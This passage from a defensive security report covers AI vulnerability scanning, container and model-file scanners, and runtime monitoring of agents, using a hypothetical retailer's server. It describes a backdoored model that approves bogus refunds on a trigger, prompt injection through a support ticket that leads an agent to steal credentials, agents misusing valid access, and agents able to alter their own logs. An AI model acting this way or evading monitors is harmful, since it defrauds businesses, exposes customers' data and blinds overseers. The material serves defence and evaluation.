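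The quality of the reports has some outside support. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Help Net Security that AI reports were "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that he now finds Anthropic's as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He particularly values reports with a working exploit, since an engineer can confirm the flaw right away. MDASH's last stage is meant to produce the same kind of evidence.

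Anthropic no longer checks every report because it could not keep up. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had identified more than 29,000 candidate flaws in six months, and people had reviewed and confirmed only about 6,000 of them. Anthropic had also sent about 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them. It sets no deadline for publishing an unreviewed finding, but if it later validates the finding, a 90-day period may begin when it tells the maintainers.

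The service therefore shifts validation from Anthropic to the maintainers. Help Net Security says it is meant for teams that already keep up with serious, verified reports and have time for more. An understaffed project may well need the scan more, but it is a poor fit for the service.

### How Akrites handles a report

Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched in June, instead checks findings before they reach a maintainer. Its founding members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three laboratories missing from the Open Secure AI Alliance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* reports that each member must lend one to ten engineers and pay a fee.

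The engineers staff a shared response team under Francis Perron. In August 2026, Perron confirmed to a security mailing list that the process has four steps (*Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*).

1. **Intake.** A report arrives and is secret from the start. The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws* explains that every report begins at "TLP:RED", the strictest label in a common scheme for sharing sensitive information. Only the team assigned to the case can open it.
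2. **Deduplication and validation.** The team merges repeated reports and checks that the flaw is real. Christopher Robinson, the project's chief technology officer, said in August that he had already received thousands of reports and that about 30% were duplicates.
3. **Repair.** The team prepares a patch, with the maintainers involved early if possible. Perron wrote that Akrites would not normally forward a raw finding.
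4. **Synchronised disclosure.** Akrites reports the flaw through the project's own security channel and coordinates publication. Help Net Security's *Critical open-source projects get a new security framework* adds that its procedures include contacting affected organisations and writing the security notice in advance.

Linux distributors already have a private mailing list where they receive fixes early so they can prepare their own packages. Perron said Akrites was still looking into how to work with such arrangements.

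Some packages have no active maintainer to receive a patch. If such a package is critical, the Linux Foundation (2026) promises that Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and release the fix itself. The promise covers the latest version, so an operator who still runs an old one would have to upgrade, which can break other software that depends on the package.

Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, the founding members' open letter, justifies the secrecy by arguing that each extra organisation that knows of an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely. This is true, but secrecy protects less than it used to. The OpenSSH project, which makes widely used software for remote access, has seen several cases in which AI tools found a flaw and a different researcher then discovered it independently. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the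 project will therefore release fixes more often instead of saving them up. An attacker could also rediscover a flaw while it sits in a confidential queue, so how quickly Akrites produces a patch matters as much as how well it keeps the secret.

It is too early to judge that speed. In August, Robinson's team had a first draft of its tools, built on a reporting platform from Carnegie Mellon University, and was about to have more experts from Akrites' own members attack and audit them. He expected the tools to start taking automated reports in September, but the Linux Foundation does not appear to have confirmed that they did.

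### Who gets a fix, and when

Poireault counts at least five initiatives of this kind in about two months, including Akrites and the Open Secure AI Alliance. The table compares Akrites with three others and with the US government's Gold Eagle programme.

| Initiative | Who takes part | Who gets the fix | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Technology companies, AI laboratories, banks | Everyone, through the original project | On coordinated publication, with help for critical infrastructure in installing it |
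| Athena | The security company Chainguard and more than two dozen founding members, including BNY, JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and Docker | Open-source projects; members also get information about the flaws | Members' information comes before publication |
| Lightwell | IBM, Red Hat and member organisations | Red Hat's business customers and the members | Members can check fixes while the flaw is still secret |
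| Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) | FINOS, a Linux Foundation body for finance, and seven financial institutions | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gold Eagle | US agencies, including CISA, the Treasury and the Department of Defense, with private partners | Open-source software and American critical infrastructure companies | Unclear |

Athena tries to get flaws fixed before they become public, a goal that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, states in a SecurityWeek article by Arghire. According to a Chainguard press release, one member, the security company Upwind, plans to combine Athena's unpublished information with its own monitoring to show customers which of their systems are affected. The coalition concentrates on libraries, containers and other components behind web browsers, data centres, smartphones and payment systems, according to InfoQ (2026).

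Lightwell starts from the needs of paying customers. Máirín Duffy of Red Hat told Poireault that it deals with the at-risk package versions in customers' systems today. This suits a bank that cannot upgrade quickly, whereas Akrites' promise for abandoned packages covers only the newest version. Cyber Magazine (2026) says members can read the source code to verify a fix and get help managing embargoes, which are agreements to keep a flaw secret until a set date. Red Hat says the aim is to turn automated discovery into stable, production-ready fixes.

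The other two are harder to assess. Poireault writes that FINOS established OSERA in June, but in mid-July the Linux Foundation (2026) said only that FINOS and the seven institutions had announced their intent to form it. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle to build a clearing house for vulnerabilities. The White House described a system to receive and patch flaws at unprecedented speed, using the government's existing powers and resources.

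Giving some organisations early warning can be reasonable, because a bank or power company may need weeks to test an update, but it puts everyone else at a disadvantage. As Akrites acknowledges in its letter, attackers can use AI to compare a published patch with the old code, work out the flaw and build an attack quickly. The retailer belongs to none of these groups, so it would receive a fix on the same day attackers could start studying it.

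The initiatives could also recreate the confusion they are meant to end. Chainguard and JPMorgan Chase belong to both Athena and Akrites, and Red Hat and IBM belong to Akrites while running Lightwell. The overlap will help if these groups share their findings. Otherwise, a maintainer could still receive several reports of the same flaw, though from three coalitions instead of thirty companies.

### Is finding flaws still the bottleneck?

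Varun Badhwar, chief executive of the security company Endor Labs, said at Akrites' launch that the hard part had always been fixing vulnerabilities, not finding them. Several organisations in this field make some version of this claim, but the evidence only partly supports it.

Maintainers are receiving more reports. The OpenSSL team told Infosecurity Magazine in August that it was getting about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about 9. Not all of these will be real flaws. In May Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. TNW (2026) reports that the models in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in a month and that patching could not keep pace.

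The evidence on repairs is weaker than the headlines suggest. At its launch in June, Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and shipped more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats*. Dividing patches by findings gives 10%, but this isn't a reliable repair rate because a finding may be a duplicate or a false alarm, and one patch can fix several flaws. If 30% of Athena's findings were duplicates, as at Akrites, and each patch fixed one flaw, the patches would cover about one in seven of the remaining findings.

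Badhwar gave an even lower figure, saying that fewer than 5% of the "thousands" of validated open-source vulnerabilities from recent months had been patched. The claim has been widely repeated, but it comes from one sentence in a press release that gave no supporting data, and Badhwar heads a company that sells security products. The timing also exaggerates the problem, because after a sudden surge in reports, many flaws will be only a few weeks old, and maintainers working at a normal pace would not have fixed most of them yet. A fair test would follow one month's flaws and count how many had a fix after, say, 90 days. None of the coalitions seems to have published such a figure.

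By November 2026, large suppliers were fixing far more flaws than a year earlier. Hackaday reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes that year, including more than 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. One release of Google's Chrome browser fixed more than 200 bugs, and an update to Microsoft's own version of Linux fixed more than 470 CVEs in its open-source packages. Companies can evidently fix flaws much faster when they own the code and pay engineers to maintain it.

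Volunteers don't have those engineers, and there is no comparable count for their projects. Anthropic has put $35 million into a fund for open-source security, which its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes as credits for using Claude. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but not for the person who has to decide whether to accept it. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's head of security, told Poireault that banks were also not equipped to fix flaws they had found using advanced models.

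The last step, deploying the fix, may be the slowest and is measured the least. *October’s Critical CVEs, Two Weeks On*, a review of several recent incidents by the security vendor Hacktron, gives examples. Plex, which makes media-server software, fixed four flaws in early August, but attackers were still using them to install malware in late October. A flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression library, was fixed on 21 October, but many programs carry their own copy of the library, and updates to those were still arriving weeks later. Somebody also tried to exploit a flaw in the programming language PHP four days before the flaw was public and before a fix was available.

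Akrites' members say they will measure success by how many systems have a patch installed, not by how many patches they publish. That is the right measure, but it is difficult to track because nobody has a register of every server that runs an open-source program. Akrites does not appear to have reported any results for it.

So the shortage has moved from finding flaws to validating them, repairing them and deploying the fixes. Flaws are being added to the backlog faster than people can clear it, which shows that many remain to be found, but we can't tell from this how many, or whether most have been found already. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a flaw that had been in a project's code for 21 years.

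### How much of this concerns AI software

Very little of this work is specific to AI systems. Microsoft's published results for MDASH concern Windows and general open-source code. Athena, Lightwell and OSERA cover software that businesses already run. Akrites does list AI infrastructure among the sectors it serves, alongside finance, healthcare and energy. None of the totals above shows how many flaws were in inference servers or other AI software.

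General security work still helps, because AI software relies on ordinary libraries. For example, one attack on vLLM combined a flaw in vLLM itself with a flaw in an image decoder. Fixing the decoder alone would have stopped that attack, even if nobody working on the decoder had heard of vLLM.

But flaws in AI software can differ from those the scanners have been shown to find. CyberGym scores a system on whether it can make a program crash, and AddressSanitizer detects memory errors. In the other vLLM flaw, Python's optimised mode removed a safety check, and the server then loaded a malicious model without crashing. A good score on CyberGym is therefore weak evidence that a harness would detect that flaw.

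Attackers already target this kind of software. In November, The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reported that CISA had added to its warnings a flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source program that uses AI to help label medical images. Before the maintainers knew about the flaw, AI agents had exploited it to gain full control of the machine.

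### The undiscovered flaw in the retailer's server

The retailer's inference server is an open-source project, so anyone may scan it. Its maintainers could apply for OSS Scanner, or the retailer could run one of the open harnesses itself. Either scan might find fault (b). If a scan finds nothing, a different tool or model, or another run of the same one, might still find a flaw. Anthropic's own service accounts for this by using later scans to look for flaws that earlier ones missed.

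If the scan does find fault (b), the retailer has a report that it probably cannot validate, about code it did not write. It can send the report to the maintainers, who may already have 70 others. Once they publish a fix and the flaw receives a CVE number, fault (b) becomes the same kind of problem as fault (a), a known flaw with a fix that nobody has installed. The flaw remains until the retailer rebuilds its container image.

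The retailer can reduce the danger in the meantime without knowing what the flaw is. In the study that TechRadar describes, Anthropic argued that defenders should spend less effort on hunting individual flaws and more on cutting off code that outsiders don't need to reach. OpenSSH, for example, let strangers reach about 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was switched off by default. A change in version 10.6 reduced the amount of code that people can reach without logging in by roughly 20%. The retailer's agent answers questions about parcels and refunds. If it doesn't need to accept pictures from customers, turning off image input would prevent attackers from reaching any flaw in the image-handling code.

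## Inspecting containers and model files

A container scan can find fault (a), the library flaw that already has a CVE number. The scanner lists the software in an image and looks up each item in databases of published flaws, so its results depend on how accurate and complete the list and the databases are. It doesn't look for errors in the code itself. The retailer's weights are in a file outside the image, and checking that file requires a different kind of scanner.

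### The steps of a container scan

Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, describe how scanners turn an image into a list of flaws. Many security teams then rank and filter the list. The whole process looks like this:

1. **Unpack the layers.** The scanner copies the image's layers and reads the files in each, without starting any of the programs.
2. **List the packages.** Installing software normally leaves a record of each package's name and version. The scanner collects these records from every layer and combines them.
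3. **Match them against databases.** It looks up each name and version and gets back the published flaws that affect that version.
4. **Rank by severity.** The team sorts the matches, usually by CVSS score.
5. **Filter by reachability.** A tool or a person works out whether the application can ever run the flawed code, and sets aside the matches where it can't.

The list from step 2, saved in a standard machine-readable format, is a software bill of materials (SBOM). It can also record how the components depend on one another. An SBOM does not list flaws, but a company that keeps one can check it against newly reported flaws without unpacking the image again. When the record of the vLLM memory leak appeared in February 2026, an operator with a stored SBOM only had to look up one version number.

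The result of step 5 can go into a second document in the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format. A VEX statement names a product and a flaw and gives a status, such as "affected" or "not affected". A "not affected" status can include a reason, such as that the product leaves out the flawed code, never calls it, or needs an unusual setting before an attacker could use it. Suppliers publish VEX files so that each customer doesn't have to repeat the investigation.

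VEX statements vary a lot in precision. Red Hat still sets the status mostly per source package, the bundle of source code from which it builds several installable packages, but plans to set it for individual libraries and files. Until then, a customer may see "affected" for a package that doesn't contain the flawed part. Some scanners also save their raw matches in VEX format, and Churakova and colleagues compared these reports. A VEX file therefore doesn't prove that anyone has assessed whether the flaws apply.

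### A worked example

Take an invented image, separate from the retailer's, for a program that processes photographs customers upload.

| Step | Result | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List the packages | 180 packages | The list omits software that has no package record |
| Match versions | 40 published flaws | The database lacks a flaw, or the supplier has repaired an old version without the scanner recognising it |
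| Rank by severity | The top score is 9.8, for a flaw in a mail library | The score takes no account of how this program uses the library |
| Filter by reachability | 6 flaws | The filter discards a flaw that an attacker could use |

The filter removes the flaw with the highest score because the program never sends mail. One of the six remaining flaws scores only 7.5, but it is in the code that opens customers' photographs, so the team should probably fix it first. The team writes VEX statements for the 34 removed flaws, explaining why each does not apply.

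The image also contains a 181st piece of software, a compression library that a developer copied in directly instead of installing as a package, so it left no record. The library has a published flaw, and the program uses it on every upload. The scanner doesn't detect the library, so it never looks it up. Later steps can't correct the omission because each works only on the previous step's output. The final report lists 6 flaws to repair and 34 explained, and looks complete even though it omits this one. Copies like this are common, as with the Brotli compression library.

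The 34 explanations can also go out of date. If the company later starts emailing receipts, the program will call the mail library, and the statement about the 9.8 flaw will be wrong even though the library hasn't changed.

Repaired old versions cause many false matches. Suppliers often fix a flaw in the version their customers already use, so that customers don't have to upgrade. Red Hat's Lightwell has a repository for this purpose, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance*. A scanner that compares only the original version numbers will keep reporting the flaw after it is fixed.

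### Scanners disagree about the same images

Different scanners often produce very different results for the same image. Churakova and colleagues ran seven tools on 48 images from Docker Hub, the largest public collection. The tools' totals ranged from 191 to 18,680 flaws. The closest pair, Trivy and Grype, shared 69% of all the flaws that either one reported. No group of five tools agreed on more than 3.4% of the flaws they reported between them. Every tool found vulnerabilities among the eight sampled images that Docker Hub listed as having none.

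The study also examined why the tools' results varied. Tools can use different identifiers for the same flaw, but restricting the comparison to one type of identifier made little difference, and the study ruled out poor SBOMs. The choice of vulnerability databases mattered most, and tools that queried similar databases tended to give similar results.

A much larger study reached a similar result. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, ran three vulnerability scanners on 52,895 images that people most often download, either directly or as the base of other images. Only 2.7% of the distinct findings were reported by all three scanners, and 66.8% were reported by only one. Part of this disagreement arose because Trivy failed on about a fifth of the images, mostly when copies of it running in parallel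 blocked each other. But if those images resemble the rest, a working Trivy would have raised the three-way agreement only to about 3.4%.

Kapelinski and colleagues recommend running at least two scanners with different databases, since the best single scanner found only 66.9% of the distinct findings. This is a sensible way to miss fewer flaws, but it also lengthens reports that are already too long to read. The median image had 205 components and 885 findings, though the findings count includes a flaw once for each scanner that reported it. The scanners found at least one known flaw in 96.3% of images and a critical one in 93.4%, so a buyer who asks whether an image has "critical vulnerabilities" will nearly always be told yes.

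Much of this comes from the base images that developers build on. One flaw in zlib, a compression library, appeared in 44.9% of the scanned images, and more than 1.1 million other images on Docker Hub inherited a layer that contained it. Images updated in the past year had a median of 414 findings, compared with 1,085 for older ones.

Scanners can also search an image for passwords and keys left inside, but these results need even more caution. One tool, TruffleHog, flagged 76.9% of the images. Kapelinski and colleagues checked a random sample of 1,100 of its hits by hand, and only three looked like working credentials. Most of the rest were harmless strings such as checksums, which programs use to detect damaged files.

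### How many matches are real?

Low agreement between scanners doesn't show which one is right. A flaw that only one scanner reports could be a false alarm or a real problem that the others missed. Someone has to examine each case to find out.

*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) covers 75 cases, each pairing an open-source project with a published flaw in a component it used. Security experts found that the flaw affected the project in only 22 cases. In 38 others, the project could not reach the flawed code.

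By this standard, the scanners did badly. Trivy flagged 50 of the 75 cases, but only 13 of those projects were affected, and it missed 9 others that were. Google's OSV-Scanner caught 17 of the 22 affected projects but also raised 45 false alarms. The study tested source code rather than finished images, and it drew its cases from popular projects where somebody had already responded to the flaw, so 22 out of 75 is not a general rate for containers. The results do show that a scanner match is weak evidence that a project is affected.

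Filtering by reachability was of limited help. On the 30 Go cases, OSV-Scanner flagged 29 without the filter, including all 7 affected projects. The filter cut the alerts to 21, but one of the 8 it removed was real. Tracing which functions call which may not show whether the program would ever take a given path, or take it with the settings that make an attack possible.

Language models did much better. GPT-5.5 classified 89.3% of cases correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 classified 88.4%, though a program that answered "not affected" every time would score 70.7%. GPT-5.5 raised fewer false alarms than Opus, but it missed about 27% of the affected projects, while Opus missed 12%. Opus is therefore the better choice here for a company that mainly worries about missing a dangerous flaw.

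VEX statements also need a correct reason, which was harder to get right. GPT-5.5 gave both the right status and the right reason in 78.2% of cases, costing about a dollar each. Some of the reasons marked wrong were defensible, because there can be several reasons a flaw doesn't apply and the study accepted only one. People find the task hard too. When the five experts first labelled the same 15 cases independently, their agreement score was 0.667, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. An expert needed about half an hour per case, so a company with 40 matches would need about 20 hours of expert time for a single image.

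### NVIDIA's workflow for sorting the matches

NVIDIA offers a workflow that automates this job. Its first version dates from 2024. NVIDIA claimed that it cut the time needed to analyze and repair a flaw from days to seconds, but the claim did not cover accuracy.

NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Analysis for Container Security* describes the current version, in which four agents work in turn:

- The **CVE Researcher** reads public sources and reports which packages, versions and functions a flaw affects.
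- The **Container Analyzer** examines the files already extracted from the image and records what they contain, how the programs start and what security controls are in place.
- The **Exploitability Analyzer** compares the two reports. It begins with fixed checks: is the package present, is the version affected, and has the supplier already repaired it? If these do not settle the matter, a language model examines whether an attacker could reach the flawed code.
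- The **VEX Categorizer** turns the verdict into a VEX statement with a reason, and records the steps that led to it.

Running the fixed checks first is a good design because a program can compare version numbers reliably and with little compute, leaving the language model only the cases that need judgment. Red Hat describes a similar workflow with NVIDIA, in which one agent writes a checklist for the particular flaw and application, and another works through it using code search tools.

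The workflow does not include a scanner, so someone must give it a list of CVE numbers, and it investigates only those. In the worked example, it would receive the 40 matches and never look for the copied library, even though it has tools for finding libraries on disk. Anything the scanner misses will therefore also be missing from the final report.

NVIDIA's description gives no accuracy figure. NVIDIA tells users to have a security analyst check all the output, and it includes test cases so they can measure the workflow themselves. *VEX-Bench* has some Red Hat authors and a very similar task, but it doesn't supply a figure either, because it tested general-purpose coding agents and not this workflow.

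An auditor would also need to know how a company had configured the workflow. NVIDIA provides a "relaxed" mode that makes the workflow more likely to give reasons such as "code not reachable" and less likely to answer "vulnerable". Two companies could run the workflow on the same image with different settings and publish different VEX statements, and both could truthfully say they had used NVIDIA's tool.

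### The software beneath the image

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, like the kernel, is part of the host machine. It lets a container use a GPU. Because it runs with high privileges whenever such a container starts, a flaw in it can allow an attacker to break out of the container.

In September 2024 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in its Container Toolkit that could give a specially made container image access to the host's files. In July 2025 it disclosed another, CVE-2025-23266, that could let an attacker run code with elevated permissions while a container was starting. On a GPU machine shared by several customers, either flaw could expose one customer's data to another.

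A scan of the retailer's image would not reveal these flaws, because the toolkit is not in the image. NVIDIA's own workflow has the same limit because it inspects only the container's files, although anyone who runs NVIDIA's language models on their own GPUs has to install the toolkit. The flaws are easy enough to find by checking the host, since they have CVE numbers and the toolkit is an ordinary installed program. The retailer rents its machine, so it should find out whether the cloud provider checks the host or expects customers to do it.

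### Why loading a model can run code

Whether loading a model file can run an attacker's code depends largely on the file's format.

Many older models use pickle, a Python format for saving objects of any kind. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a pickle file is a series of instructions. Python loads the file by running them in order to rebuild the saved object. Most of the instructions are harmless, such as creating a list or filling in values, but some can import a function and call it, because Python cannot rebuild certain complicated objects any other way. An attacker can therefore make a file that calls a function of the attacker's choice. The code runs as soon as someone loads the file, before anyone uses the model, with the same permissions as the program that loaded it.

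Safetensors, Hugging Face's alternative, removes this possibility by storing only data. A file holds the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, and the loader copies them into memory without running any code from the file. NVIDIA describes the format as a guarantee against remote code execution and reports that Hugging Face has offered it to the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees one of the main software libraries for building models. The guarantee does not cover flaws in the program that reads the file, or other files that people download with the weights.

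Pickle is declining but still common. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular model repositories created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026. The publishers of these files included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and one file had 7.2 million downloads a month. A company that refused all pickle files would have to give up some mainstream models.

A restricted loader lets a model file call only functions on an approved list. In a test, one such loader, PickleBall, blocked all 84 malicious files but also refused to load 51 of 252 harmless ones. Users whose models won't load may well turn the protection off.

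### What model-file scanners catch

Most model-file scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and compare the functions the file would call with lists of dangerous or permitted ones. This method is quick, but the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. For instance, many image-recognition models need a general-purpose function to look up their own parts by name, and an attacker could use that function too.

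Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, took a different approach with a tool called ModelShield. It loads the model in an isolated process, gives it a made-up input and records what it asks the operating system to do. It flags the file only if it sees a harmful pattern, such as reading a private key and then sending data to an outside address. They compared ModelShield with four scanners that only read the file:

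| Scanner | Malicious files caught, of 84 | False alarms, of 252 harmless files | Share caught of 41 malicious uploads from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 56% |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 93% |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | Not measurable |

The last column matters most. ModelScan and PickleScan caught around nine in ten malicious files in an established test collection, but far fewer of those recently uploaded to Hugging Face. This is probably because scanners are updated to recognise published examples, so a good score on an old collection is weak evidence that a scanner will detect new attacks. ModelShield has no score in the last column because Ali and Case used it to find the 41 malicious files, out of 145,000 they scanned on three platforms, so any it missed are not counted.

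Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One of these gave its maker remote control of the victim's machine and had 108 downloads over three days before ModelShield detected it. Malicious models of the kind this method can detect therefore seem to be rare.

ModelShield caught only 47 of the 84 files, but 23 of the 37 it missed did nothing harmful when they ran. Most of these 23 only printed a message to show that an attack was possible. Others needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. A user could reasonably ignore a file that prints a harmless message, but a security team would still want to know that somebody had hidden code in a model. Running a file reveals only what it does on that occasion and on that machine.

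DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, works out what a pickle file's instructions would do without running the dangerous ones. It then uses a language model to classify the result as an ordinary model or an attack. It caught all 92 malicious files in their own collection and raised false alarms on 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. PickleScan also missed none of the malicious files it could read, but it wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PickleScan because Hugging Face had no valid scan result for most of the harmless files, and 21 were included because Hugging Face, which uses PickleScan, had labelled them unsafe.

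DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on its language model, so a report that a file "passed DITTO" would mean little unless it named the model. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly harmless demonstrations. With a small Gemini model, it made no mistakes. In 7 of 20 false alarms, the default model's reasoning correctly identified the file as harmless, but it labelled the file malicious anyway.

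The two studies also disagree about existing scanners. Ali and Case found that Fickling caught 2 of 84 malicious files, while Qin and colleagues found that it caught nearly 99% of those it could read. The malicious files largely come from the same collection, so the difference probably comes more from how each team ran the tool and counted its failures than from the files themselves. In both studies, Fickling flagged nearly every harmless file, so it is useless as a filter at its default settings.

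*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face combines the results of several scanners into a single label, displaying the most severe one that any of them gives. This rule reduces missed attacks but adds false alarms. Among the 8,859 popular files with a valid result in Qin and colleagues' study, about a third had the label "caution" and 21 had "unsafe", but all 21 turned out to be harmless. Another 685 pickle files had no valid result, so the absence of a warning did not always mean that a scanner had checked the file.

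### Safe to load, but not safe to use

All of these scanners check whether loading or running a model attacks the computer, not whether the model gives good answers. Qin and colleagues list backdoored models and models trained on corrupted data as separate risks, and DITTO doesn't address either.

Suppose two Safetensors files contain the same number of weights in the same arrangement, but the model in one of them approves bogus refunds. Neither file contains code, so both are equally safe to load. The files differ in the values of their weights, and scanners have no list of dangerous values to check against.

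Running the model under ModelShield would not help much, because the made-up input would almost certainly not contain the trigger phrase. Even if it did, the model would only produce text approving a refund. ModelShield monitors for suspicious requests to the operating system, so it would not flag that text. The harm happens later, when the retailer's harness acts on the text and pays the refund.

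### Faults (a) and (e) on the retailer's server

A container scan should find fault (a), the library with the published vulnerability, if the library has a package record and the scanner's database includes the flaw. The retailer can improve its chances by running two scanners with different databases. The scans will probably also return hundreds of other matches, so the retailer needs to work out which ones an attacker could reach through a customer's message. If the flawed library is among those, the retailer should rebuild the image with a repaired version of the library and scan it again. If someone copied the library in by hand, the scan will miss it, and the retailer would have to learn of the copy from whoever built the image.

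None of the scans will find fault (e), the backdoor. The container scanner never opens the weights file, and a model-file scanner would correctly report that the file contains no malicious code. If the specialist firm had published the model as a pickle file, the retailer could remove any hidden code by converting it to Safetensors, but the conversion would copy every weight exactly, so the backdoor would remain.

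## Inspecting a system while it runs

Even if every file on the retailer's server were in order, the agent could still open payment records unrelated to the customer it is serving. Reading the files cannot reveal fault (c), so someone has to examine the system while it runs.

An operator can check an agent by recording what it does, or by sending it test inputs and looking at the replies. The operator can also restrict what the agent is able to do, which is a control rather than a check, though suppliers often sell the two together. In the retailer's case, a log would show that the agent opened a stranger's payment details at 14:05. In a test, a member of staff would pose as a customer and try to get the agent to open someone else's details. A restriction would make the database reject the request. A buyer needs to know which of these a product does, because a recording tool may not stop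 a breach, and a test may not include the input that causes one.

### From the prompt to the tool call

Uber monitors its employees' agents with a system called ADR (agentic AI detection and response). *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works on company MacBooks, where staff use coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. These agents reach files, databases and outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools.

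Many companies already run software that monitors laptops at the operating-system level. It records the files a program writes, the other programs it starts and the network connections it opens, but not the prompt that led to these actions. An agent that saves a settings file and an agent that steals a password may perform much the same operations, so these records alone are often not enough to tell them apart.

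ADR gets the missing information from logs that the agents' own programs keep on the laptop. Once an hour, a small program called the sensor reads the logs and joins the scattered entries into complete sessions. Each session contains:

- the user's prompt;
- the reasoning that the model wrote before it acted;
- every tool call, in order, with its inputs and results;
- the tools and software packages available to the agent.

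Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a support ticket, and the agent then reads the laptop's login keys and contacts an outside web address. Either step could be legitimate in another session, but neither is needed to summarise a ticket. Uber staged an attack of this kind, copying one the security company Zenity had published. A malicious email automatically created a ticket containing hidden instructions, which the agent followed when it read the ticket, a technique called prompt injection. ADR flagged the hidden instructions, the reading of the credentials and the outgoing transfer.

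The reasoning in ADR's logs is text that the model wrote, and it may not accurately explain why the model acted. NVIDIA and Uber therefore slightly overstate what ADR does when they say it reconstructs the "full causal chain" of an agent's activity. The logs are also stored on the machine where the agent works, so an agent with enough access could delete or alter them. Monitoring at the operating-system level is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's own logs. A company concerned about both problems needs the agent's logs and operating-system monitoring.

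The records are themselves sensitive. Uber keeps them for 13 months, removes passwords and keys where it can, and lets only its security staff read them.

### Two tiers of analysis

Reading every session closely with a strong language model would be expensive, so ADR reviews them in two tiers. A quick check with one model (GPT-4o in the published tests) dismisses sessions that are clearly harmless and passes on anything doubtful. A second model (Claude Sonnet 4) then investigates. It can read the source code of the tool the agent used, look up known attack techniques and check the company's policies.

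Li and colleagues tested this on ADR-Bench, a set of 302 tasks they wrote themselves, largely from Uber's experience. The first tier settled 40.7% of the tasks on its own. Tasks cost 2.4 cents each on average, so 200,000 real sessions a day would cost about $4,800 if they resembled the benchmark.

The first tier also filters out some real attacks, although Uber designed it to pass on anything doubtful. When the team removed it and sent everything to the second model, ADR caught 80.5% of the attacks instead of 66.7%, but raised two false alarms instead of none and cost 29% more. Uber kept the first tier because it would rather miss some attacks than flood its analysts with alerts. A company with fewer sessions and more to lose from each might reasonably remove it.

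The table compares ADR with three other detectors, on ADR-Bench and on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection.

| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks caught, of 42 | ADR-Bench: false alarms, of 260 harmless tasks | AgentDojo: attacks caught, of 38 | AgentDojo: false alarms, of 55 harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
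| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

ADR did best on both benchmarks, but its lead was much smaller on the one Uber did not write. There, ALRPHFS raised no more false alarms than ADR but missed six attacks that ADR caught.

For the retailer, the most important result is in ADR-Bench's "permission abuse" category, in which an agent uses valid access to reach data outside its task. This closely matches fault (c). ADR caught one of the five attacks in this category. Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they provide no evidence that ADR is good at catching such attacks. Removing the second model's access to company policies made little difference to the benchmark results. Li and colleagues think this is because most of the attacks in the benchmark break obvious security rules. An agent that reads the wrong customer's record with a valid key is a subtler case, because it may break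 only the retailer's own policy.

Uber also tries to find new attacks before criminals do. A program generates variants of known attacks, runs them in an isolated environment and scores each one with the formula F = ε × σ × τ^1.2. ε measures how far the attack gets, σ how natural it looks and τ how much damage it could do, with the exponent giving extra weight to damage. The program uses the best variants to generate new ones, and successful attacks go into the reference material that the second model uses. The search always ends, because the team sets the survival rate so that each round is smaller than the last. If one attack in five survives and each survivor produces four new ones, 100 attacks become 80, then 64. Any attack that the search never generated will still be missing from the reference material.

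### Two hundred false alarms a day

Li and colleagues describe a deployment that reached 7,200 machines and handled more than 10,000 sessions a day. NVIDIA reported 200,000 daily sessions in August 2026, so the published accuracy figures come from a system with about a twentieth as many.

At that scale, even a very accurate detector creates a lot of work. Assume that it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions:

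200,000 × 0.001 = 200 false alarms a day

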